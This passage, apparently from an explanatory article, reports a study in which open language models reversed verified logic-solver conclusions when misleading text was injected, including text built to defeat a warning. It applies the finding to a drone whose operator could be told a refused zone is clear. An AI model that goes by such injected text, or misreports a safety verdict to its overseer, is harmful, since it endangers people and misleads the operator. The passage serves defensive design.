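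Huang and Deng gave five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, verified answers to small logic problems and asked them to report the conclusions. Under neutral conditions, the models reversed the conclusion in only 4 of 240 cases, all involving Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers added misleading text, such as a note that the result came from an outdated version of the problem, the models reversed the conclusion in 61% of cases. A warning in the prompt not to trust such text reduced this to 14%, but text written to defeat the warning raised it to as much as 43%. Larger models may do better, but the study didn't include any.

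In 57% of the reversals without the warning, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Software that checks only whether the model quoted the verdict correctly would miss all of these. The reliable solution is to have ordinary software, not the model, convert the verdict into the final answer.

In the park, the software would send the refusal for c2 straight to the flight controller and show the operator that `may_enter(c2)` failed because of `person_below(c2)`. The model could still add an explanation, but it would not affect the motors or the displayed verdict. This separation matters most when the software asks for human approval, because an operator who reads only the model's claim that c2 is clear and the warning is outdated may approve a flight that the program has just refused.
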